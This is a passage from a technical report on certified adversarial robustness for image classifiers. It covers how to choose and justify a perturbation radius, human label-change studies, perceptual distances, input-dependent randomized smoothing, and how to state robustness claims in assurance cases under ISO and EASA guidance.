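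The agreement threshold has a large effect when few people label each image. With five labellers and a rule that four must agree, an edit that leads 70% of people to choose a new label will count as a label change only 53% of the time. Under a simple majority rule, it would count 84% of the time. The stricter rule is therefore less cautious, because it lowers the measured label-change rate and makes a large radius look safer. Reporting the full distribution of answers lets readers apply their own rule.

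Participants also need a "cannot tell" option, which corresponds to the garbage class ⊥ in the definition of ε*(x). Without it, they have to guess when an image shows nothing recognisable, and their guesses count as labels. In a task with only "car" and "not car", someone who sees a grey blur will probably choose "not car". An unreadable picture of a car then counts as an apparent label change, and an unreadable picture of a tree counts as a correct answer.

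Some images need expert labellers. Redgrave and Czajka used photographs of 200 bird species, which most people can't name, but their participants only had to say whether an image looked altered. A study of label changes on the same photographs would need birdwatchers to label the images and design the edits, since an amateur might not know which markings separate two species. Medical scans would likewise need experts for both tasks. Gaziv and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using nine familiar groups of animals, so their results provide little evidence about finer distinctions, which smaller edits can presumably change.

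### Distances that imitate human judgement

Experiments like these are slow, so researchers have looked for a formula that predicts the answers. The best-known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal numbers instead of the pixels. At each layer, the method scales the numbers for each position to unit length and divides them by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate. If φ(x) is the list of all these numbers, the distance between two images is

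d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original version also weights the numbers to fit a set of human judgements. DreamSim, a newer distance, combines features from several networks.

In the usual test, people see a reference image and two distorted copies and choose the copy closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, compared several distances on 36,344 such questions and on the 12,227 where the answers were unanimous. They then altered the copy that each distance had correctly ranked as closer, to see whether the ranking would flip. One attack could change each pixel value by just under 4/255, and another could change only one pixel.

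| Distance | Agreement with people, all questions | Unanimous questions | Flipped by changes under 4/255 | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM (local brightness, contrast and structure) | 63.1% | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS (network features, tolerant of texture changes) | 68.9% | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

Guessing would score 50%. LPIPS predicts people's choices best of these four, but changing one pixel in a 64 × 64 image reverses most of its correct rankings. *LipSim* (2023) reports a similar weakness in DreamSim, using changes of up to 1.0 in L2, and proposes a replacement that is provably resistant to small changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a more resistant version of LPIPS, but without a proof. Perceptual distances like these can also replace L2 or L∞ in a certificate.

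In these attacks, a tiny change produces a large distance, so a harmless edit may fall outside a perceptual radius. Underestimating a change is more serious for a certificate, because an edit that looks large to people but has a small computed distance could bring another class inside the ball. Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence on this with two attacks designed to stay within a given LPIPS distance. At the same limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the images from one attack and 27% of those from the other, although the first may not always have used the full distance.

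Laidlaw and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people notice a change. They calculated it from averages for each type of attack, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for single images. An earlier experiment, in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that pixel norms, SSIM and norms of network features all failed to match the changes people could just notice.

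Even a perfect predictor of whether people notice a change, or how similar they find two images, wouldn't identify the largest change that preserves the label. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the original photographs, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. An LPIPS radius large enough to include that harmless crop would also include a typical 8/255 attack, and attacks of that size have changed what people see in some CIFAR-10 photographs.

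## Alternatives to one fixed radius

The label-change distance ε*(x) varies from image to image, so a single radius for a whole dataset will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others. The easiest way to avoid choosing one is to report results at every radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) propose plotting the share of inputs on which a model fails at each ε. Readers can then look up any radius, but the curve doesn't show where true labels start to change.

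The curve also depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, switching norms only stretches the curve. For a classifier with a curved boundary, Göpfert and colleagues construct a set of points all at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary. The L2 curve jumps from 0% to 100% failures at that radius, while the L∞ curve rises in steps.

### A radius for each pair of classes

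Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to attack than others, which suggests giving each pair its own radius. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a certificate that could do this. The user fills in a table of costs, which lists how harmful it is to mistake each class for each other class. The certificate then rules out only the costly mistakes. For a particular wrong class j, the radius is

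R_j = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)),

where p_j is the share of noisy copies that get the label j. This is Cohen and colleagues' formula with class j in place of the runner-up, so the radius is at least as large as the usual one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a digit get the label 3 in 80% of cases, 8 in 15% and 7 in 1%. The radius is 0.47 for the 8 and 0.79 for the 7. If an attacker changes the image by 0.6, the prediction may become 8, but it can't become 7.

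This guarantee is weaker than the usual one but less likely to force an error. Certifying "not a 7 within 0.79" forces a wrong answer only if some image within 0.79 really is a 7. Each R_j therefore has to stay below the distance at which the true label can become j. For most classes, that distance is larger than ε*(x), the distance to the nearest other class.

Xin and colleagues choose pairs of classes by how harmful it would be to confuse them, but they test every pair at the same L2 radius, usually 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network to avoid mistaking one class for one particular other class, and certified 92.4% of that class's images against the mistake, compared with 50.4% for plain training with Gaussian noise. When they counted every wrong label for a class as harmful, they certified 54.8%. Overall accuracy was about 67%, slightly higher than with plain training. In a comparison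 with less noise, an earlier certified method by Zhang and Evans (2019) did almost as well on a single pair (92.4%, against 93.5% for Xin and colleagues), but its overall accuracy was lower, at 61.2% against 80.9%.

They also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions, weighting a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Their training raised the certified share of the heavily weighted cases from 11.8% to 34.4%, but the classifier recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions.

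### A radius for each image

Some training methods set a separate radius for each image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses the margin, the distance from an image to the model's decision boundary. The method searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction and trains the network at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* also gives each training image its own radius.

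Both methods change only the training, so the radius for certifying the finished network must still be chosen separately. The margin can't determine this radius because it measures how far an input is from where the model's prediction changes, rather than where the true label changes. If a network's prediction stays the same when an added stroke turns a 1 into a 4, its margin in that direction is large, and maximising margins does not push the network to correct the error.

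*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* suggests image contrast as a guide to choosing the radius that doesn't depend on the model. In its examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, low-contrast images turned into other objects at radii where high-contrast ones still looked the same. The link between contrast and radius is a hypothesis based on looking at sample images, but it makes sense for L∞, where faint objects are the easiest to replace.

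Another problem with calculating the radius from the input is that the attacker may already have changed the input. An L∞ change of size ε can shift an image's contrast, measured as the standard deviation of its pixel values, by at most ε. A system that uses contrast can therefore base the radius on the lowest contrast the original image could have had. In randomized smoothing, the same problem has led to invalid certificates.

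### Noise that depends on the input

In randomized smoothing, low noise limits the radius and high noise reduces accuracy. Several papers tried to avoid this compromise by choosing the noise level σ separately for each image, usually to maximize its radius, and then applying the standard formula. But the proof of that formula assumes the same σ throughout the ball. If the attacker moves the image to a point where the method chooses a different σ, the prediction there comes from a different smoothed classifier, which the proof doesn't cover.

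Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, give a counterexample in two dimensions. The underlying classifier returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 elsewhere. At a point 50 units away, hardly any noisy copies land in the circle, so the vote is 0 and the method keeps raising σ to get a larger radius. With σ = 20, the formula gives a radius of about 77, which is large enough to reach the origin. At the origin, however, the method can settle on a σ below 0.25. Nearly all the copies then stay inside the circle and the vote is 1, so the certificate is false. If the method had used σ = 20 at the origin too, nearly all the copies would have landed outside the circle and the vote would have been 0, as certified.

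In images, even a small difference in σ matters. Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 27.7 when σ is 0.5 and about 24.9 when σ is 0.45, varying by only about 0.3 in each case. A network could distinguish the two noise levels by length alone and give each a different label. The proof uses only the votes, so it cannot rule out such a network. Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much σ can fall within the ball before certification becomes impossible. When a label wins 99.9% of the vote, σ must stay above 95.3% of its value at the centre on CIFAR-10, and above 99.4% on ImageNet.

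Their own method stays valid by letting σ change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of L2 distance and assuming the worst possible σ at each distance. It certifies slightly more images than constant noise does when σ is around 0.12 or 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't change significantly. The calculation is too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

Another repair keeps σ unrestricted but adds a memory. The system stores the certified ball around each input it has processed and gives any later input in that ball the same label. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) notes that such additions sacrifice performance to keep the guarantee valid. They also make the label depend on the order of the inputs, so two phones with the same classifier can label the same picture differently. Súkeník and colleagues point out that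 the radius formula then loses its meaning. With only 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, such a system could give every image a radius of 4 or 5 and probably never have a conflict.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve the problem by also certifying the choice of noise level σ. One smoothed classifier selects σ for the image from a short list and certifies a radius R_σ within which the selection can't change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ and certifies a radius R_c. The standard proof applies within R_σ because the noise level is constant there, so the final radius is min(R_σ, R_c). Each certificate is allowed a 0.05% chance of failure, which keeps the total at the usual 0.1%. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

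The table compares their method with constant noise on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 70.5% |
| 0.50 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 8.8% |

Choosing σ per image beats a constant σ of 1.0 in every row and still certifies some images at a radius of 1.75, where a constant 0.5 certifies none. But at the smaller radii it is two to four points worse than a constant 0.5, even though only the per-image method used a classifier fine-tuned for the task. On ImageNet, a constant 0.5 is also slightly better at every listed radius up to 1.5. Sun and colleagues still improve on the best earlier method with input-dependent noise, which certified 39.2% at a radius of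 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

The noise selector is trained to choose the σ that gives the largest certified radius. The radii therefore vary with how easy an image is for the model, and nothing keeps them below ε*(x). Fixing this requires no new proof, since a certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller one. The hard part is estimating ε*(x) for an image, after which one can report the smaller of the estimate and the certified radius.

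### Training that allows the label to change

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* illustrates the problem with adversarial training at a large radius by showing a frog that, at 16/255, looks partly like a deer but keeps the training label "frog". With one standard method, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 81.1% to 64.9%.

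The paper's alternative, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, raises the radius gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255 it trains in the usual way. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of altered image:

- For changes meant to preserve the object, the attack looks for an image that fools the network but has a small LPIPS distance from the original. The network learns to keep its original prediction.
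- For changes likely to alter the object, the attack has no LPIPS limit. The training target is a mixture of the network's prediction on the original and its prediction on a version with an equal or larger change, so the network can partly change its answer.

During training, the method uses the network's own predictions on the altered images in place of the oracle, so nobody has to label them. The justification is that attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that resemble another class.

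The results below are for a large network on CIFAR-10. The baseline is AWP, a strong form of ordinary adversarial training. Square and Ray-S are attacks that don't use the network's gradients. According to the paper, they usually leave the object recognisable.

| | Baseline | Oracle-Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Square and Ray-S, 16/255 | 30.9% | 35.3% |
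| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 23.1% | 26.6% |

On a smaller network, removing both special steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. This would be expected if the steps let the network change its answer on some images whose object had changed, but it isn't proof, because all these scores use the original labels and no one checked what people saw. The method also assumes that every change up to 12/255 preserves the label, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that clearly showed another class at 8/255.

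Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (2022) that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far away in certain directions, which lowers accuracy. Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training, adds deliberately mislabelled examples, and they report better accuracy with no loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins, and uses a second network as a teacher to moderate them. Excessive margins would help explain why Tramèr and colleagues saw networks become too invariant at distances beyond their training radius.

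The evidence for all these methods is empirical. They produce networks that withstand particular attacks, but none of them certifies that the prediction changes when the object changes.

### Definitions that use the true label

A more basic solution is to change what counts as a failure. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) count a perturbation only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the altered input the same label as the original. They show that robustness and accuracy do not have to conflict under this definition.

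The three-switch example from the start of the report shows the effect. The true label is "yes" only when all three switches are on, and the attacker may flip one.

| What counts as a failure | Perfect classifier | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer in the ball that differs from the original label | 50% | 12.5% |
| The same, but only where the true label is unchanged | 0% | 12.5% |
| Any answer in the ball that differs from that point's own true label | 0% | 50% |

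Suggala and colleagues' definition, in the second row, no longer penalises the perfect classifier, but it also ignores every invariance-based error. For example, when two switches are on and the attacker turns on the third, the correct answer becomes "yes", so the classifier that always answers "no" is wrong. Only the exact-in-the-ball definition, in the third row, counts this error.

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the radius at each point should depend on where the labelling process switches from one class to another. In the terms used here, this keeps ε below ε*(x) everywhere. The labelling process is unknown in practice, so they derive the radius from the distances between training points with different labels. They prove that this works for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier as the data grows, provided each input has only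 one possible label.

With a finite dataset, a radius set at half the distance to the nearest training example of another class can be far too large. For the average MNIST test digit, this radius is about 0.495 in L∞, well above the 0.4 at which hand-made edits changed most labels.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, drop the requirement that the prediction stay constant. Let p(x′) be the true class probabilities of an altered image and q(x′) the probabilities that the model assigns. The model should minimise the largest value of

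D(p(x′), q(x′))

in the ball, where D is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If an image is halfway between a frog and a deer, the ideal model gives each class a probability of 50%. A model that always returns the true probabilities has a score of zero at any radius, so accuracy and robustness have the same ideal solution.

The difficulty is that p(x′) is known only for the original images, and even there only through a single label. If D obeys the triangle inequality, then

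D(p(x′), q(x′)) ≤ D(p(x), q(x′)) + D(p(x′), p(x)).

The first term on the right compares the model's prediction with the original label, as ordinary adversarial training does. The second measures how much the true label changes between x and x′. Training cannot reduce this second term, and calculating it requires the oracle. It is small only if the true label hardly changes within the radius, which is the assumption the new definition was supposed to avoid.

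All three definitions describe the goal better than requiring a constant prediction does, but none can yield a certificate for photographs, because the proof would need a formula for the true label throughout the ball. Such formulas exist only for artificial data, such as Gosch and colleagues' graphs.

### Certificates in other distances

A certificate could keep its usual form but use a better distance, so that it covers more harmless changes and fewer harmful ones. Let d be the distance between the features that a network φ computes from two images, as in LPIPS. If a two-class score depends only on these features and is Lipschitz in d, it gives a certified radius in d, just as a Lipschitz bound in pixel distance gives a radius in pixel distance.

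*LipSim* builds its distance from a network whose features can't change faster than the pixels do, so tiny pixel changes can't take an image outside the ball. Its published guarantee covers the distance under small L2 changes, not a classifier's label. If φ has a Lipschitz bound of 1, d(x, x′) is never larger than the L2 distance. For a classifier built on such features, a certificate of radius r in d would therefore cover every L2 change up to r, as well as larger pixel changes that barely affect the features.

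The same bound also means that if an edit with an L2 length of 2 turns a 3 into an 8, the two images are at most 2 apart in d. So the label-change distance in d is never larger than in L2, and a radius that is too large in L2 is also too large in d. The new distance helps only if it shrinks harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the picture, more than it shrinks changes to the object.

Lemma 4, which equates a perfectly aligned distance with a perfect classifier, limits how far improving the distance can go. Every improvement lets a certificate cover more harmless changes before it reaches another class. But as long as some pair of images remains in the wrong order, some harmless change is farther away than a harmful one, and no radius separates them. Göpfert and colleagues give another reason why no norm can match human perception. How easily people notice a change depends on the image,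 whereas a norm gives the change the same size in every image.

Certificates for specific transformations don't need a general distance between images. A rotation certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for every angle up to a stated limit. Smoothing can provide one by adding random noise to the angle instead of the pixels. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a label wins 99% of the vote, the usual formula gives a radius of about 23 degrees. The proof requires that turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives the same result as turning it by 15. This is only approximately true for digital images because each rotation estimates new pixel values, so a valid certificate must also bound that error.

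A rotation certificate covers harmless changes that a pixel norm can't safely include, such as the slight rotations that Sharif and colleagues found to be very large in L∞. People can also check a rotation limit much more easily than an L∞ radius. An L∞ ball contains far too many images to inspect, but there are only 61 rotations of a digit between −30 and 30 degrees at one-degree steps. Labellers could look at all of them and find the angle at which a 6 stops being a clear 6, which happens long before it becomes a 9 at 180 degrees.

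However, the certificate covers only that one transformation. A rotation certificate may be enough for a camera that someone could mount at an angle, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit individual pixels. Certifying combinations, such as rotation with a change of brightness and a small L∞ perturbation, covers more attacks, but the set of possible images again becomes too large for people to check.

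## Setting, testing and stating the radius in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. Anyone who uses a certificate in that argument has to justify the radius as well as the proof. The justification starts with what an attacker could do to the system, because nobody chose the benchmark radii for a particular system.

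### What the attacker can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the dataset and may add any perturbation up to a size ε. Many of these papers suggested that the danger lies in changes nobody can see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example. Going unnoticed may let an attacker deny the attack or repeat it for longer, but attacks usually work even when the changes are noticeable.

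They sort attackers by what the input has to preserve:

| The attacker's input must | Example | Is there an original to measure from? |
|---|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None found | Yes |
| Keep the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a boxing match that viewers can still enjoy | Yes |
| Look like a genuine input | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and the guards | No |
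| Carry some content or function | A spam advertisement, or malware that still works | No |
| Meet no condition | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | No |

A radius measures distance from an original. Spammers can write each advertisement from scratch, so a certificate around someone else's email does not limit what they can send.

Attackers may also have an easier option than altering an image. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. If attackers can submit any number of images, they can try unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and robust training can make it easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

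The assurance case should state who chooses the original image, where the attacker can change it, and whether a person will see the result. It should also explain why the attacker would bother to perturb the image.

### From the attacker to a required radius

Sometimes the equipment limits how much an attacker can change an image. In a hypothetical factory, a camera reads the hazard symbols on chemical drums, and an attacker can reach the cable between the camera and the computer. Nobody watches the images, so the change doesn't have to be imperceptible. Tests show that the receiver drops any frame in which interference shifts a pixel value by more than 3/255. Adding 1/255 for measurement error gives a required radius of 4/255 in L∞.

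If a person checks the inputs, the required radius is the size of change at which that person would reliably notice something wrong and act on it. This size has to come from a test under working conditions, because published studies differ widely in how often people notice changes, even at the same radius.

No norm gives a usable radius for an attacker who only has to preserve the content. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for an L∞ radius of 0.3. Their attack could freely change any pixel more than two steps from a bright stroke. The digits stayed readable, but the attack fooled the network every time. The changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to include them would also have contained images of other digits. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, typically fooled the network within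 six tries.

A certificate can cover only part of what such an attacker can do, so the assurance case has to explain what protects the system from the rest.

Rounding the requirement up to a familiar benchmark value means training for a larger radius, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which attacks must make up at least 7.1% of inputs before one defence beats an undefended network.

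The same calculation works for the CIFAR-10 models of Melis and colleagues. Their 8/255 model is 25.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than their 2/255 model. If only certified answers count as correct under attack, it is at most 35.8 points more accurate on images attacked at 8/255. When all errors are equally harmful, the larger radius is better only if attacks of that size make up at least 25.5/(25.5 + 35.8), or about 42%, of all inputs.

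### When the requirement is above the upper limit

Next, the team should compare the required radius with the estimated upper limit, which is the largest radius at which labels rarely change. Dataset checks can quickly rule out some values, but estimating the limit requires people to look at altered images. If the required radius is below the limit, the team should certify at the required radius and not claim a larger one just because it can be certified.

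If the required radius is above the limit, a better model won't solve the problem, but there are other ways to deal with it.

Encrypting and authenticating the drum camera's signal would stop an attacker on the cable from changing the pictures undetected, so the radius required for that attack would fall to zero.

A team can raise the upper limit on the radius by excluding images whose labels are easy to change. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on proofs about neural networks, uses "domain" for the inputs a network has to handle. One example is a face-recognition domain that requires faces of at least 40 × 40 pixels. A minimum size like this helps in L2. Replacing a 10 × 10 object with something that differs by a quarter of the pixel range takes an L2 change of 0.25 × √300, or about 4.3, compared with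 about 17 for a 40 × 40 object. Subtler edits could still change the label with a smaller L2 change, so the team has to test the new limit too.

Developers can add other controls, which also work against attacks that no radius covers. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a phone that checks a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as its picture. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a social media site can ban a user at the first forbidden upload.

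The team can narrow the claim by certifying a smaller radius and listing the attacks that remain possible, by certifying only against the most harmful mistakes, or by using different radii for different images. A narrower claim doesn't make the attacker weaker, so someone still has to accept the remaining risk.

### Two claims with separate evidence

The sentence "the model is robust to changes of up to 4/255" combines a claim about the model with a claim about the images. An assurance case should state them separately.

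| | Prediction claim | Label claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The model gives the same answer everywhere within ε of x | Every image within ε of x that has a valid label has the same label as x |
| Evidence | A proof for each input | Attempts to change the label, judged by people |
| Strength | Certain, or subject to a stated failure probability | A confidence bound that covers only the kinds of edit tried |
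| Suitable owner | The engineers who train and verify the model | The people who define the classes, such as safety inspectors |
| Check again after | Any change to the model or the verification software | Any change to the camera, the classes or the kind of image |

The assurance case needs both claims. To conclude that the system withstands the attacker, the case also needs evidence that the attacker can't make changes larger than ε.

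Separate owners for the two claims are useful because a larger radius makes the prediction claim look more impressive and the label claim harder to defend. If the model's developers own both, nobody has a reason to object to a radius that is too large.

The label claim isn't about the model, so its evidence remains valid after retraining. Hu and colleagues derived requirements for car recognition from human judgements, and these have the same advantage. The requirements don't depend on the vision component's internals, so engineers can apply them to the next model without repeating the experiment.

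The label claim must also specify what the label describes. The label should be the symbol that a trained inspector sees in the picture, rather than the symbol on the drum. If an attacker on the cable makes the picture show a different symbol, the original prediction is still right about the drum. But the model will give the same answer to a genuine picture with the same pixel values, such as one of a poorly lit drum that carries the other symbol, and there the answer will be wrong.

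### An invariance test

An invariance test checks the label claim by looking for counterexamples. The team randomly samples images of the kind the system will process and gives each one to an editor who knows the classes well. The editor tries to turn the image into an example of another class, using software that blocks any change larger than ε. The editor can start from edits suggested by a program and should have a fixed time limit, which the report must state.

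Other people then label the edited images without knowing the original label or the editor's goal. They also see unaltered images, and they can answer "cannot tell". An image counts as changed if the labellers agree on a different class for at least one of its edited versions.

Finally, the team runs the model on the relabelled images and scores it against the new labels. If the model was right about the original and has a valid certificate there, it must get the relabelled version wrong. This step therefore also checks the prediction claim. If the model gives the new label, there is an error in the proof or the software, or a randomized certificate has failed, as it can with small probability.

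Random selection is necessary for estimating a rate. If the editors could change the label of a share v of all images, the probability that they would fail on n random images in a row is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on v at 95% confidence:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no changes in 59 images, v is at most 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 images, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

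The team should also give the editors a second set of images chosen because they look easy to change, such as faint symbols or images from similar classes. Success on these images would show which ones to exclude or treat separately, but it wouldn't give a rate for the whole dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team with the drum camera has 2,000 labelled test images. At the required radius of 4/255, the model is correct and certified on 1,640 of them, so its certified accuracy is 82%. The team also considers 8/255 because it is the usual value for CIFAR-10. Editors spend half an hour on each of 299 random images, which takes about 150 hours per radius.

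| | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (c) | 82% | 61% |
| Labels changed, out of 299 | 0 | 9 |
| Upper bound on v, 95% confidence | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Certified and correct throughout the ball | 81% to 82% | 56% to 61% |

The last row uses the accounting rule, which here puts this share between c − v and c. At 4/255, label changes that such editors can make could affect at most one of the 82 points.

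At 8/255, the model's own results on the relabelled images narrow the range. If the model was correct and certified on the originals of six of the nine changed images, those six certificates guarantee wrong answers on the changed versions, and the other three never counted towards the 61%. Six cases out of 299 give an upper bound of 3.9% at 95% confidence, so the lower end of the range rises from 56% to about 57%.

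The 82% also comes from a sample. With 2,000 images, the team can be 95% confident that the true certified accuracy is at least 80.6%. Subtracting the 1% bound on v leaves 79.6%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure holds with at least 90% confidence.

These figures support a radius of 4/255. It meets the requirement and has higher certified accuracy than 8/255, and the editors found no label changes at that radius. Increasing it to 8/255 would add protection against interference that the receiver already blocks.

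The 1% bound covers only the edits that such editors can find in half an hour. As with the MNIST digits, a better method might succeed on some of the same 299 images, and testing more images wouldn't make up for a weak method. The bound also assumes that the factory's future images will resemble the test images.

The team could write its claim like this: "For 82% of test images, the model's answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change of up to 4/255 per pixel value. Trained editors, given half an hour per image, could not change the visible symbol within that limit in any of 299 random images. With 95% confidence, such editors could succeed on at most 1% of images."

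### What a certificate means once the system is in use

Certified accuracy is measured on test images with known labels, but a deployed system receives unlabelled images that an attacker may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate for such an image does not show whether it has been altered.

For example, suppose an attacker changes a picture by 0.8 in L2 and the prediction changes from right to wrong. The original can have a certificate of radius 0.3 and the altered picture one of radius 0.4, because the two balls don't overlap. Someone who has only the altered picture would then see a valid certificate for a wrong prediction.

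But the certificate on the altered picture still shows that an attacker limited to changes of 0.4 could not have caused this error. With that limit, the original would have been inside the altered picture's ball and would have received the same label. More generally, as Cullen and colleagues accept, an attack can't have changed the prediction if the attacker's limit is no larger than the certified radius. The evidence for that limit is therefore as important as the proof.

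A certified prediction may be wrong even without an attack. In the drum example, suppose the model also has certificates on 60 test images that it misclassifies. It then has 1,700 certified predictions, and 3.5% of them are wrong. An operator who sees a certificate on a new picture needs this error rate, which certified accuracy leaves out.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that users may take the word "guaranteed" to mean that the model is safe from attack in general, and then neglect other protection. They call this security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but add little protection. They ask for research on how the wording affects users' expectations, so for now the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

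Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker. Someone who can see the certified radius knows that no smaller change will succeed, and can start searching at that distance. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The main argument for certificates is that testing has a poor record. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than their evaluations had suggested. A valid certificate can't fail in that way against changes within its radius. Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is an improvement, but expect the false confidence to cause harm.

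Much of their criticism concerns how people present certificates and what users infer from them. An assurance case can address that by stating the radius, the attacker's limit and the share of certified predictions that are wrong, but it can't make a certificate cover an attacker who works outside the chosen norm.

### What the standards require

The ISO standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is the closest match to this topic. It explains how to use mathematical proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks. A robustness check ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The first edition, published in 2023, was still current in July 2026.

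ISO requires a developer who claims that an output stays the same to define the set of inputs over which the claim should hold. The standard's clause on this criterion gives no value for the radius. ISO adds that the criterion depends on existing knowledge of the expected output and suits sets of inputs "where the expected answer is known to be similar". The developer therefore has to establish that the correct label stays the same across the set before using the method. In one of the standard's examples, a photograph of a car should keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees, but the example gives no reason for choosing 5 degrees.

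The standard also has clauses on checking class separability during design and measuring the effect of perturbations during verification. Another part of the series, on statistical methods, was still an ISO draft in June 2026, although voting had closed.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), advises developers to verify that a model remains stable under the disturbances they expect in operation, such as sensor noise. They should also test it in adverse conditions, including on adversarial inputs. These objectives set no radius either. EASA considers formal proofs a promising way to verify stability but notes that current methods seem limited to the neighbourhood of individual inputs.

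EASA suggests that developers could use an optimisation program to find adversarial inputs, then add them to the training data to make the model more robust. When the radius is large, some of those inputs may show a different object from the original, so someone should look at them before adding them with their original labels.

EASA also expects developers to repeat the stability checks when they move an approved model to a different setting, such as another airport. Developers need to recheck the label claim too, because objects at the new site may be smaller or fainter.

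EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it opened for comment in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. A team can use it to describe the attacker in standard terms, but still has to work out how large a change that attacker can make.

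### What to report

*Machine Learning Robustness* (2024) defines a model as robust if a specified range of input changes doesn't push its performance below a permitted level. A robustness claim is therefore incomplete without both the range of changes and the permitted level. For a certificate, a report should state:

- the radius, the norm, the image size and the scale of the pixel values
- what the attacker can change, and the evidence for that limit
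- which attacks the radius leaves out, and what protects the system against them
- certified accuracy, the number of test images, and the share of certified predictions that are wrong
- the training radius, and for randomized smoothing also the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the failure probability
- who edited and labelled the images in the invariance test, how long the editors had, how many labels changed, and the confidence bound on v
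- who owns each claim, and which changes to the system require a new test

Several signs suggest that someone chose the radius badly:

- The only reason for the number is that other papers use it, or that it was the largest the method could certify.
- The attacker can easily make changes larger than the radius, and no other control stops them.
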